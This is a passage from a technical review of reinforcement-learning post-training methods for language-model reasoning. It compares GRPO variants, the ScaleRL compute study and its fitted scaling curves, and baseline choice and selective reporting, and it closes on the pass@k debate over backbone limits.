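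One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Another group found signs of this in 2025, and Wu and colleagues confirmed them. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue that memorized questions are not the main cause. Neither model could complete any of the Operation questions from memory, yet random rewards improved both models' scores on them. They propose that poor rewards work when a model can already solve many of the problems given several attempts. But rewarding wrong answers lowered both models' scores on another set of puzzles that Wu and colleagues place in the same category. A model that cannot recite a question may also have trained on similar ones.

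The difference between Qwen and Llama seems to come from their earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained both with GRPO on as few as eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 30 points on MATH500. Llama-3.2-3B memorized the eight problems within 55 steps and gained 11 points. Llama's results on mathematics also got worse once half the training labels were wrong. After further training on mathematical text and on worked reasoning, a Llama base model could also learn from few problems and noisy rewards.

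A new technique that adds three points to a Qwen model's mathematics score may therefore only be bringing out skills from pretraining a little faster. Testing the technique on Llama, or on a task that the model cannot yet do, would help to check this. So would a control run with random rewards, because a gain that also appears with random rewards does not come from better use of the reward.

### Fourteen recipes on one small model

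In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning* (2026), Zhou trained the 1.5B R1-Distill backbone with 14 recipes under shared settings. Each run lasted 675 steps, with groups of eight rollouts, two updates per batch and an 8K limit. The table gives the average over the six mathematics tests that Hochlehnert and colleagues used. GMPO uses a geometric mean over the tokens of a rollout to reduce the influence of extreme importance ratios.

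| Recipe | Average | Recipe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 38.0 | PPO | 47.9 |
| DAPO | 45.7 | GRPO without KL penalty | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 46.4 | RLOO | 48.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 47.2 | GMPO | 48.5 |
| GRPO with IcePop | 47.3 | Dr. GRPO | 48.6 |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 47.4 | REINFORCE++ with group baseline | 48.6 |
| GSPO | 47.5 | SAPO | 48.9 |
| GRPO | 47.8 | | |

Training with any of the recipes added at least 7.7 points, and the recipes differed from one another by at most 3.2. SAPO scored highest, 1.1 points above GRPO, but Zhou's GRPO includes a KL penalty and SAPO does not. SAPO leads GRPO without the penalty by 0.7 points, the same as its lead over RLOO, which is 21 months older.

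Even these small differences may be noise, since Zhou reports only one score per recipe. If 14 equally good recipes had a standard deviation of 0.95 points between training runs, the best and worst would typically differ by 3.2 points, which is the spread in the table. In 2026, other teams mostly measured standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.0 points, so the table is not enough evidence to rank the middle ten or so recipes.

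The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. Zhou reported a score of 19.6% on AIME 2024 for the starting model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the same model. If Zhou's tests used the 8K-token limit from training, the starting model would often have run out of tokens, and part of the ten-point improvement would come from learning to finish within the limit.

This is one author's study of one small model, so it is limited evidence on its own. Li's comparison is stronger in that it repeats many of its runs, but it mostly covers DPO and related methods, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers instead of fresh rollouts. Li trained 20 variants of DPO five times each. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for multiple comparisons, even though the best led by 4.1 points.

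A re-test can also produce a poor score because the tester has not reproduced the technique correctly. In Li's few results for GRPO variants, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs, while CISPO reached 5.2%, far below the untrained model's 31.2%. MiniMax had used CISPO successfully on a model 300 times larger, and it worked in Zhou's runs, so the most likely cause of the low score is Li's implementation.

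### Removing ratios and clipping

Some parts of elaborate methods may be unnecessary if simpler methods score about the same. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed the importance ratio and clipping from GRPO, kept its group-based advantages and KL penalty, and called the result RGRA. They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with answers of at most 512 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five English mathematics tests.

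| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA (no ratios or clipping) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RGRA with raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

RGRA did slightly better than GRPO on all three models. On two Chinese tests it led by about 3.6 points with each Qwen model but trailed by 3.5 with Llama. Replacing the group-based advantages with raw rewards was more harmful, lowering the larger Qwen model's score by 7.4 points. Ignoring wrong answers especially hurt the smallest model, which ended up below its starting score of 19.8%.

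The results support keeping the group baseline and learning from failures. They provide less evidence about clipping, which has no effect when every update uses fresh rollouts. An unclipped policy gradient collapsed in the stress test by Qi and colleagues.

### Whether small tests miss gains that need scale

Small, short runs are clearly a poor test of some of the newer methods. Zhou tested GSPO and IcePop on a model without experts, but both address problems that are worst in mixture-of-experts models. Clipping rules also had less effect because Zhou made two updates per batch, while DAPO and MiniMax made 16. And 675 steps are too few to show whether a method prevents a later collapse.

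Rankings can also change with model size. In Li's study, a DPO variant called SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. This is only indirect evidence about GRPO variants, because Li tested none above 1.5 billion. Formatting also affected the scores. The 3-billion-parameter backbone scored 62.9% with a lenient reading of its answers and 10.7% with a strict one.

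The reply does not apply to gains that the original papers reported on small models. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models that other teams had released, so a difference in scale cannot explain why the Open-RS gains disappeared. There is also no reason to assume that scale favors the newer method, because if a technique only speeds up learning, its lead shrinks in longer runs.

Confirming or refuting a published gain takes long runs, preferably repeated. JustRL used about 11,500 GPU-hours, which would cost $23,000 at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed. Detecting a two-point difference between two methods on one 1.5-billion-parameter model would take four runs of each at that length, even if runs varied by only one point. Those eight runs would use about 92,000 GPU-hours and cost about $184,000. Few groups can pay that for every new technique, and the first large-compute comparisons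 did not appear until October 2025.

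## ScaleRL and the non-additivity of combined tricks, from October 2025

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large-compute comparison of these methods. The team, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test changes to GRPO. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the ceiling its score would approach with unlimited compute, then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. Several changes raised the ceiling when added to a basic recipe, but removing any one of them from ScaleRL hardly changed ScaleRL's ceiling.

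### Fitting a curve to each run

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the POLARIS team's mathematics problems and held out 1,000 of them for validation. Every 100 steps, the policy wrote 16 answers to each held-out problem. With 16,000 answers, random sampling gives the score a standard error of at most 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for AIME at 16 answers per problem. The team fitted these scores to an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

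$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the score after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Well past the midpoint, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to $1/C^B$, so when $B = 2$, each doubling of compute cuts it to about a quarter.

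Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 and both have $B = 2$. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 2,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.282 |
| 4,000 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| 16,000 | 0.549 | 0.604 |

A team that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast recipe, and one that stopped at 4,000 would see a tie. The fitted curves would show that after 4,000 GPU-hours the fast recipe could gain only 0.02 more, while the slow one could gain 0.08.

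Khatri and colleagues tested such forecasts by training the 8B model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many for R1-Zero, but on older chips. A curve fitted to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores in the second half stayed close to the curve.

### Adding one change to the base recipe

The base recipe was GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping bound and no KL penalty. The team first replaced the usual alternating phases of generation and training with PipelineRL, in which the generating GPUs receive each new version of the policy immediately, even partway through a rollout. This reduces idle time and keeps the rollouts closer to on-policy. With PipelineRL in place, the team tested further changes one at a time.

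| Change | What it replaced | Effect on the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the output layer | lower precision | rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO | DAPO's loss | rose by a large margin |
| Prompt average | rollout average | highest of three averaging rules |
| Dividing advantages by the batch standard deviation | each group's standard deviation | about the same |
| Leaving zero-variance groups out of the average | counting them | rose |
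| Dropping prompts once the policy solves 90% of attempts | sampling all prompts throughout | rose |

These ceilings come from fairly short runs. Most of the tests lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits exclude the first 1,500, when scores climb too quickly to follow the sigmoid. That leaves roughly 13 to 17 evaluations to fit three parameters. The base recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more than 10% of its rollouts hit the length limit, so its ceiling is extrapolated to compute levels that the recipe could not reach.

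CISPO's lead over DAPO's loss also depends on how well the team tuned DAPO's loss. Its fitted ceiling rose as the team raised the upper clipping bound, then fell once the bound was too high. CISPO gave about the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

### Removing one part of ScaleRL

ScaleRL combines PipelineRL, CISPO and the other changes in the table. It also stops overlong reasoning by inserting a sentence saying that time is up, after which the policy has to give its answer. None of these parts was new. The Interconnects newsletter article *How to scale RL* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which the key ideas are already public but open laboratories lack the resources to combine them well.

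For the leave-one-out tests, Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on 80 GPUs. They fitted each curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked the fit against the rest. To estimate the error margin, they trained ScaleRL itself three times. The fitted ceilings differed by at most 0.015 from their center, so the team treats differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

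The ceilings in the leave-one-out tests all fell within that margin. Reverting to DAPO's loss, to lower precision, or to the rollout average made no clear difference to $A$. Replacing the inserted sentence with DAPO's length penalty did not help either.

The removals mostly affected how quickly the policy approached its ceiling. To compare speeds, the team fixed $A$ at its average over all the runs and refitted the curves. $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the midpoints were equal, the run with DAPO's loss would need about 22% more compute than the CISPO run to reach 95% of its total gain.

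That difference is less certain than the result for the ceilings. Khatri and colleagues say that the error margin for $B$ is hard to estimate, and they ran each removal only once. In another experiment, they varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size. They judged the curves essentially unchanged, yet the fitted $B$ ranged from 1.92 to 2.44. Part of that range arises because a fit can compensate for a lower $A$ with a higher $B$, which fixing $A$ prevents.

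In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues still list the loss function and 32-bit precision as choices that raise the ceiling. Their tests support this for the base recipe but not for ScaleRL on the 8B model, so whether a choice raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe.

### Non-additivity for two tricks

Let $S_0$ be the score of a base recipe, $S_a$ and $S_b$ the scores after adding trick $a$ or trick $b$ alone, and $S_{ab}$ the score with both. The *interaction* between the tricks is their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains:

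$$I = (S_{ab} - S_0) - (S_a - S_0) - (S_b - S_0) = S_{ab} - S_a - S_b + S_0$$

The tricks are additive if $I$ is zero and non-additive otherwise. Rearranging the equation gives the points lost by removing $a$ from the full recipe:

$$S_{ab} - S_b = (S_a - S_0) + I$$

A leave-one-out test therefore measures a trick's separate gain plus the interaction. If $I$ is negative, adding the trick to the base improves results more than removing it from the full recipe hurts them, as happened with ScaleRL and with Rainbow's double Q-learning. The removal effect is larger if $I$ is positive, which is why the losses from removing VAPO's tricks one at a time added up to more than its total gain.

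$I$ can differ from zero for several reasons. One is that two tricks may fix the same fault. Suppose the base recipe scores 0.52 because of a fault, and either trick alone fixes it and raises the score to 0.61. Using both still gives 0.61, so $I$ is −0.09, and removing either one does not lower the score.

Alternatively, one trick may need the other, as most of VAPO's changes needed critic pretraining. $I$ is then positive.

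A ceiling can also hide how much the two tricks contribute. Suppose each trick halves the midpoint of a curve with $R_0 = 0.20$, $A = 0.61$ and $B = 2$. The midpoint is 4,000 GPU-hours with neither trick, 2,000 with one and 1,000 with both. The table gives scores in percent and gains in points.

| GPU-hours | Neither | One | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
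| 1,000 | 22.4 | 28.2 | 40.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | +6.5 |
| 4,000 | 40.5 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 24.6 | 18.1 | −6.5 |
| 16,000 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | −1.3 |

Each of these two tricks halves the compute needed to reach any given score, and together they cut it to a quarter. Their combined gain in points, however, is larger than the sum of their separate gains in a short run and smaller in a longer one. By 16,000 GPU-hours, all the versions score so close to the ceiling that neither trick seems to matter much.

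Testing for every interaction quickly requires too much compute. ScaleRL has eight parts, which give 256 possible combinations. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, testing them all would take about 4.1 million GPU-hours, ten times the compute budget of the whole study.

### Why precision and loss type overlap

Using 32-bit precision mattered in the base recipe but not in ScaleRL. The best explanation is that 32-bit precision and CISPO address the same problem. Lower precision distorts the importance ratios, which can make DAPO's loss drop useful tokens. The distortion does less harm under CISPO, which keeps every token.

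The precision fix raised the ceiling by 0.09 on the base recipe, but removing it from ScaleRL changed the ceiling by no more than about 0.02, so its interaction with the rest of ScaleRL is between about −0.07 and −0.11. ScaleRL differs from the base recipe in more than its use of CISPO, so this doesn't show that CISPO alone makes the fix redundant.

A limit shared by all the recipes may also contribute. The base recipe with only the precision fix already had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, the same as full ScaleRL, so perhaps no recipe could do much better with this model, batch size and length limit. But such a limit would not explain the team's result on Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, where ScaleRL did better with the precision fix than without it. The precision problem is probably worse in mixture-of-experts models, because it can also affect routing.

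Such a fix also seems to help more when the fault is worse. *Tmax* (2026), which trains agents to use the command line, found 32-bit precision in the output layer especially important for Qwen 3.5 but not for Qwen 3, where the engines' probabilities were close even without it.

Truncated importance sampling and the FP16 number format both address the gap between the training and inference engines, but FP16 worked better when Nohara and colleagues trained the 1.5B R1-Distill backbone. Both of their runs in BF16 with truncated importance sampling diverged, and switching to the more precise FP16 made training stable. In FP16, the importance-sampling correction made no noticeable difference to the gap.

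### The case for keeping redundant parts

Khatri and colleagues keep the parts that seemed redundant on the 8B model because they may matter elsewhere. Their evidence is good for the precision fix, which helped on Scout. For CISPO, they note that it makes faster progress and works with different caps. DAPO's loss might reach the same ceiling with careful tuning, but the tuning takes extra runs.

GSPO was also insensitive to small changes in its clipping range, but the team first had to widen the range about tenfold from the published setting. Some GSPO runs then collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier copy of the policy fixed this on the 8B model but not on Scout. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) likewise reports that GSPO failed to converge consistently on a mixture-of-experts model, although GSPO was the baseline against which the developers compared their own method. Both results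 conflict with the experience of the Qwen team, which had adopted GSPO partly because it was stable on mixture-of-experts models.

The argument for keeping redundant parts is weaker for choices such as dividing advantages by the batch standard deviation. This made little difference when the team added or removed it, and they did not identify a setting where it becomes decisive. Keeping it does little harm, but its presence in a successful recipe is not evidence that it works.

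### Larger runs with higher ceilings

Longer rollouts, larger batches and a larger model raised the ceiling more clearly than any of the algorithmic choices did in the leave-one-out tests.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling $A$ | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, batch size 768, 14K-token limit | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| With a 32K-token limit | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| With a batch size of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
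| Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The longer limit and the larger batch each raised the ceiling by 0.035, but the runs took more than four times as long to make half of their gain, so anyone relying on a short test would have rejected both. Scout outperformed the 8B model with a sixth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

### Limits of the fitted ceilings

Nearly all the evidence about individual choices comes from one 8B model trained on mathematics. The error margin of 0.02 comes from repeated runs of ScaleRL, which is unusually stable, so the ceilings of less stable recipes probably have larger margins.

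The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. This makes the curves smoother, but a recipe can raise scores on these problems without raising them elsewhere. In runs with smaller batches, scores on outside tests stopped rising early while validation scores were still improving.

The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the type of curve. Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, in which the distance to the ceiling is $D/C^B$ for a constant $D$. For the 100,000-hour run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the policy would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 from both starting points. This consistency is a good reason to prefer the sigmoid for this run, but the team could tell which curve was right only because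 it had trained for so long.

### Log-linear laws for shorter runs

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the middle of a sigmoid is nearly a straight line. A run that ends there contains little information about the ceiling, so some researchers fit a log-linear law instead:

$$R_C = R_{\text{ref}} + b \log(C / C_{\text{ref}})$$

$C_{\text{ref}}$ is a chosen amount of compute, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score there, and $b$ is the slope. This law has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts impossible scores. For the slow recipe in the earlier example, a straight line that matches the curve at its midpoint predicts 0.83 at 16,000 GPU-hours, while the curve gives 0.60.

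In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two laws by training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. Both laws fitted the scores about equally well over the first 200 steps. The team then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run with code leveled off, and the sigmoid predicted its later average score better.

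The paper proves that in a simplified model of training, either law is a good approximation over a short enough stretch, so it does not favor the log-linear law in general. A good fit over such a stretch is weak evidence about how training will continue.

The same experiments show that a ceiling fitted to a short run can be unreliable. For the run with code, the fitted ceiling on the programming test LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling on MATH500 was 100%, the highest value the team allowed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn against treating such figures as long-run limits.

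Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose the log-linear law because most of their runs ended well before leveling off. They trained small language models on human chess games, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. Only the runs of the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, had enough data to fit a sigmoid.

The results suggest that the backbone largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the higher it scored after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest budget. The slope $b$ also increased with the amount of pretraining data. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

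### Partial checks by other teams

No full replication of the ScaleRL study appears to exist. One would cost at least $800,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for older chips. But other teams have used the study's curve or tested some of its conclusions in different settings.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied the same sigmoid to a system that learns to prove theorems. When the team randomly dropped half the data points, the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1%, so they treat smaller differences with caution. They also use the fitted curves only to supplement long runs.

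The choice of score affects how well a scaling law predicts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in two video game environments and found Elo ratings, which measure relative strength, much more predictable than average points per game. An accuracy curve must eventually level off because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, whereas Elo has no maximum. A policy's accuracy could therefore level off while its Elo keeps rising.

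In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts, rollouts per prompt (the group size) and training steps. All three models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, improved quickly with small groups but leveled off at lower scores, and kept improving for longer with larger groups. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. In one set of runs, which tested groups of up to 2,048, groups of 512 remained the best at the highest budgets. Khatri and colleagues had found that group size hardly mattered, but they tested only 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt and expected clearer differences with larger batches.

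The two studies also differ on zero-variance groups. Leaving them out of the average raised the ceiling in Khatri's base recipe. Cheng, Xie and colleagues, whose loss included KL and entropy terms in some runs, found that filtering out these groups made training more stable but lowered scores, so their final recipe keeps them.

The best way to divide a fixed compute budget can depend on the type of reward. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with matched budgets. When simple rules computed the reward, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute to update the policy. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, partly because running that model used some of the budget. A curve fitted with one kind of reward may therefore give poor predictions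 for another.

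## Whether the gains have shrunk

DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024 in January 2025. DAPO gained 20 in March and VAPO gained 10 in April. In November, JustRL beat the best earlier recipe on its backbone by less than one point. These figures are not directly comparable, so their decline doesn't establish that improvements are getting harder to find. R1-Zero's gain is over its base model before reinforcement learning, while the others are over earlier recipes. The backbones also differ, and a point is worth more at some scores than at others.

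### A common scale

Suppose one change raises a score from 30% to 50%, and another raises a score from 90% to 93%. The table compares the two gains on several scales. The log-odds of a score $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The last two rows give the factor by which a team would have to multiply its compute to get the same gain without the change. This assumes that scores follow the curve $A \cdot C/(C+h)$, where $C$ is compute, $A$ is the ceiling and $h$ is the compute needed to reach half of $A$.

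| Scale | 30% to 50% | 90% to 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 20 | 3 |
| Share of errors removed | 29% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Compute factor, ceiling of 100% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Compute factor, ceiling of 95% | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The 20-point gain is almost seven times as large in points and about twice as large in log-odds. But if the ceiling is 95%, the 3-point gain is worth slightly more compute than the 20-point gain. Compute saved is the most useful scale, but it requires a fitted curve for each recipe, and few papers publish one. Calculating log-odds requires only the two scores. With a ceiling of 100%, log-odds also measure compute on this curve, because the odds equal $C/h$ and so double when compute doubles.

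Log-odds also have some support in theory. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, study the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. If the backbone solves a prompt with probability $Q$, their formula for the trained policy's success rate $f$ rearranges to

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = e^{1/\beta} \, \frac{Q}{1-Q}.$$

Training therefore adds the same amount, $1/\beta$, to the log-odds of success on every prompt. The log-odds of a test average do not follow this rule exactly. Multiplying the odds by 2.33 raises a test average from 50% to 70% if the policy solves every problem half the time. If it solves half the problems 10% of the time and the rest 90% of the time, multiplying the odds on each problem by 2.33 raises the average only to 58%. Log-odds are still a fairer scale than percentage points, but small differences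 in them mean little.

### The gains by date

The table adds two results to those already described. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests AVSPO, a method for groups whose advantages have collapsed to zero. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tests VEPO, a method meant to keep the policy exploring. Scores are for AIME 2024 unless the table names another test. Only rows with the same label in the last column are comparable.

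| Date | Change and baseline | Backbone | Score (%) | Log-odds gain | Training | Noise in points | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | GRPO over no training (R1-Zero) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.6 to 77.9 | 2.95 | 101,000 GPU-hours | far below the gain | none |
| Feb 2025 | DeepScaleR over no further training | R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.9 to 40.2 | 0.46 | 3,800 GPU-hours | up to 1.6 from sampling | 1.5B |
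| Mar 2025 | DAPO over plain GRPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 30 to 50 | 0.85 | half of DeepSeek's updates | up to 1.6 from sampling | 32B |
| Apr 2025 | VAPO over DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 to 60 | 0.41 | 60% of DAPO's updates | three runs within 1 | 32B |
| Jun 2025 | CISPO over DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | no change | 0 | half of DAPO's steps | one set of curves | 32B |
| Aug 2025 | ProRL-V2 over DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 40.2 to 51.9 | 0.47 | over 16,000 GPU-hours | up to 1.6 from sampling | 1.5B |
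| Oct 2025 | 32-bit output layer over ScaleRL's base recipe | 8B model | fitted ceiling, 52 to 61 | 0.37 | about 4,000 GPU-hours | about 2 | none |
| Nov 2025 | JustRL over ProRL-V2 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 51.9 to 52.6 | 0.03 | 11,500 GPU-hours | up to 1.6 from sampling | 1.5B |
| 2026 | SAPO over GRPO without KL penalty (Zhou) | R1-Distill 1.5B | six tests, 48.2 to 48.9 | 0.03 | 675 steps | one run each | none |
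| May 2026 | AVSPO over GRPO | Qwen2.5-14B | MATH-500, 72.5 to 78.9 | 0.35 | five runs each | 1.1 and 0.9 between runs | none |
| Nov 2026 | VEPO over GRPO | 7B model | six tests, 58.9 to 61.1 | 0.09 | three runs each | about 0.4 between runs | none |

The 1.5B series shows the clearest decline, from 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.03. But ProRL used at least four times as many GPU-hours as DeepScaleR, so its gain comes partly from extra compute. JustRL aimed to simplify the recipe rather than maximize the score, so its small lead does not show that a larger one was impossible.

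The gains in the 32B series shrink only if DAPO's gain is measured from its own baseline. Measured from the 47% that DeepSeek had reached with GRPO, DAPO's gain is only 0.12 in log-odds, and VAPO's later gain is more than three times as large. CISPO then halved the number of steps without raising the score, an improvement that would not appear in a table of score gains.

### Baselines and selective reporting

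Most scores in the table lie between 30% and 80%, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the small gains. It matters more for the strongest models. Ring-1T scored 93.4% on AIME 2025, only 1.1 points above a Qwen3 model, but in log-odds that difference equals a rise from 50% to 54%.

The choice of baseline matters more. VEPO raised pass@32 on the 7B model by about 1.3 points over GRPO but by only 0.4 over AEPO, a competing method, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 1.1. New papers often still measure themselves against GRPO, an algorithm from 2024. If each year's improvements built on the last, gains over GRPO should grow with time, and in the table they do not. (Some of these baselines may include fixes published since 2024, which would hide part of the progress.)

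Weak baselines can also make a late gain look large. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, AVSPO beat GRPO by 5.6 to 9.6 points in all eight comparisons, each with five runs per method. This looks like good evidence against a simple decline, but some of the gain probably comes from a weak baseline. The paper's GRPO baseline scored only 49.8% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while Ge and colleagues' GRPO runs on the same model scored 87% even on the harder part of GSM8K. Ge and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, which may account for part of the gap.

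Selective reporting can make gains appear to shrink even if the true gains never change. Suppose every new technique has a true gain of one point, each team trains the new and old methods once, and only teams that measure a gain above two points publish. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average published gain is 7.3 points. If better evaluation reduces the standard deviation to 1 point, the average falls to 2.8.

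*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeated one run of a 4-billion-parameter model three times and found a standard deviation of 5.1 points on AIME but only 0.2 points on the average of all its tests. Early papers that relied on AIME alone were therefore much more likely to report lucky results than later ones that average six or nine tests.

Results from a single random seed can be misleading. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), a method called Sign, which drops the subtraction of the group mean, scored 93.6% on GSM8K with seed 42, 11.5 points above Dr. GRPO. With the next two seeds, its lead was only 2.2 and 3.7 points. The gain did not carry over to MATH-500, where Sign averaged 29.3% and Dr. GRPO 32.3%.

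Testing many variants has a similar effect. The best DPO variant in Li's comparison had a $p$-value of 0.013. That would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 in a paper about that variant alone, but not at 0.0026, the threshold after correcting for 19 comparisons.

### The backbone limit and the pass@k dispute

Gains could also shrink because reinforcement learning has reached the limit of what a particular base model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for such a limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, sampling up to 1,024 answers to each problem. The trained models did better with one answer per problem (pass@1), but the base models overtook them as the number of answers, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics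 problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. If the trained model always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, both scores become 60%. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

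Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Programming tests, where guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every $k$ tested.

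The team also retrained one backbone with PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO under the same settings, and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell below the base model's pass@256. This gap ranged from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO, a difference of only 1.3 points between algorithms. Pass@256 is not a realistic target for pass@1, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 256 tries is correct. Even so, with a gap this wide, the small difference suggests that the algorithms were similar to one another rather than that they had all reached the backbone's limit.

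Ni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their formula. If training multiplies the odds of success by 10, the success rate on a prompt rises from 50% to 91%, or from 1% to 9%, but stays at zero if the model never solved the prompt before training. In their GRPO runs, Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 points on MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B only 1.4, while on a set of medical questions Llama gained 16.7 points and Qwen 5.2.

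The formula limits the gains only for a fixed reference model and a fixed penalty. If a team replaces the reference model with the trained policy, as ProRL did, the next round can multiply the odds by 10 again. Without a KL penalty, as in DAPO, the best policy solves every prompt that has any chance of success. A practical limit remains, because training cannot reinforce a right answer until the policy samples one.

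*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit by training models to produce a particular movie quotation. When only the exact words earned a reward, a model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned it. When the reward rose with the similarity between the output and the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach behavior that the backbone almost never showed. The limit therefore depends on the reward as well as the backbone. But rewarding partial progress requires knowing what progress looks like. In the paper's mathematics experiment, a second model gave credit for five parts of a known solution, which is a kind of hint.

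Later experiments also found that coverage does not always shrink. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51% and the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9%. On mathematics tests, pass@1024 mostly fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The ProRL team had reported wider coverage after long training, and QuestA's experiments had linked wider coverage to harder problems.

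Cheng and colleagues then used a language model to sort solutions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 against 3.24. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because the base model might have used them in a larger sample.

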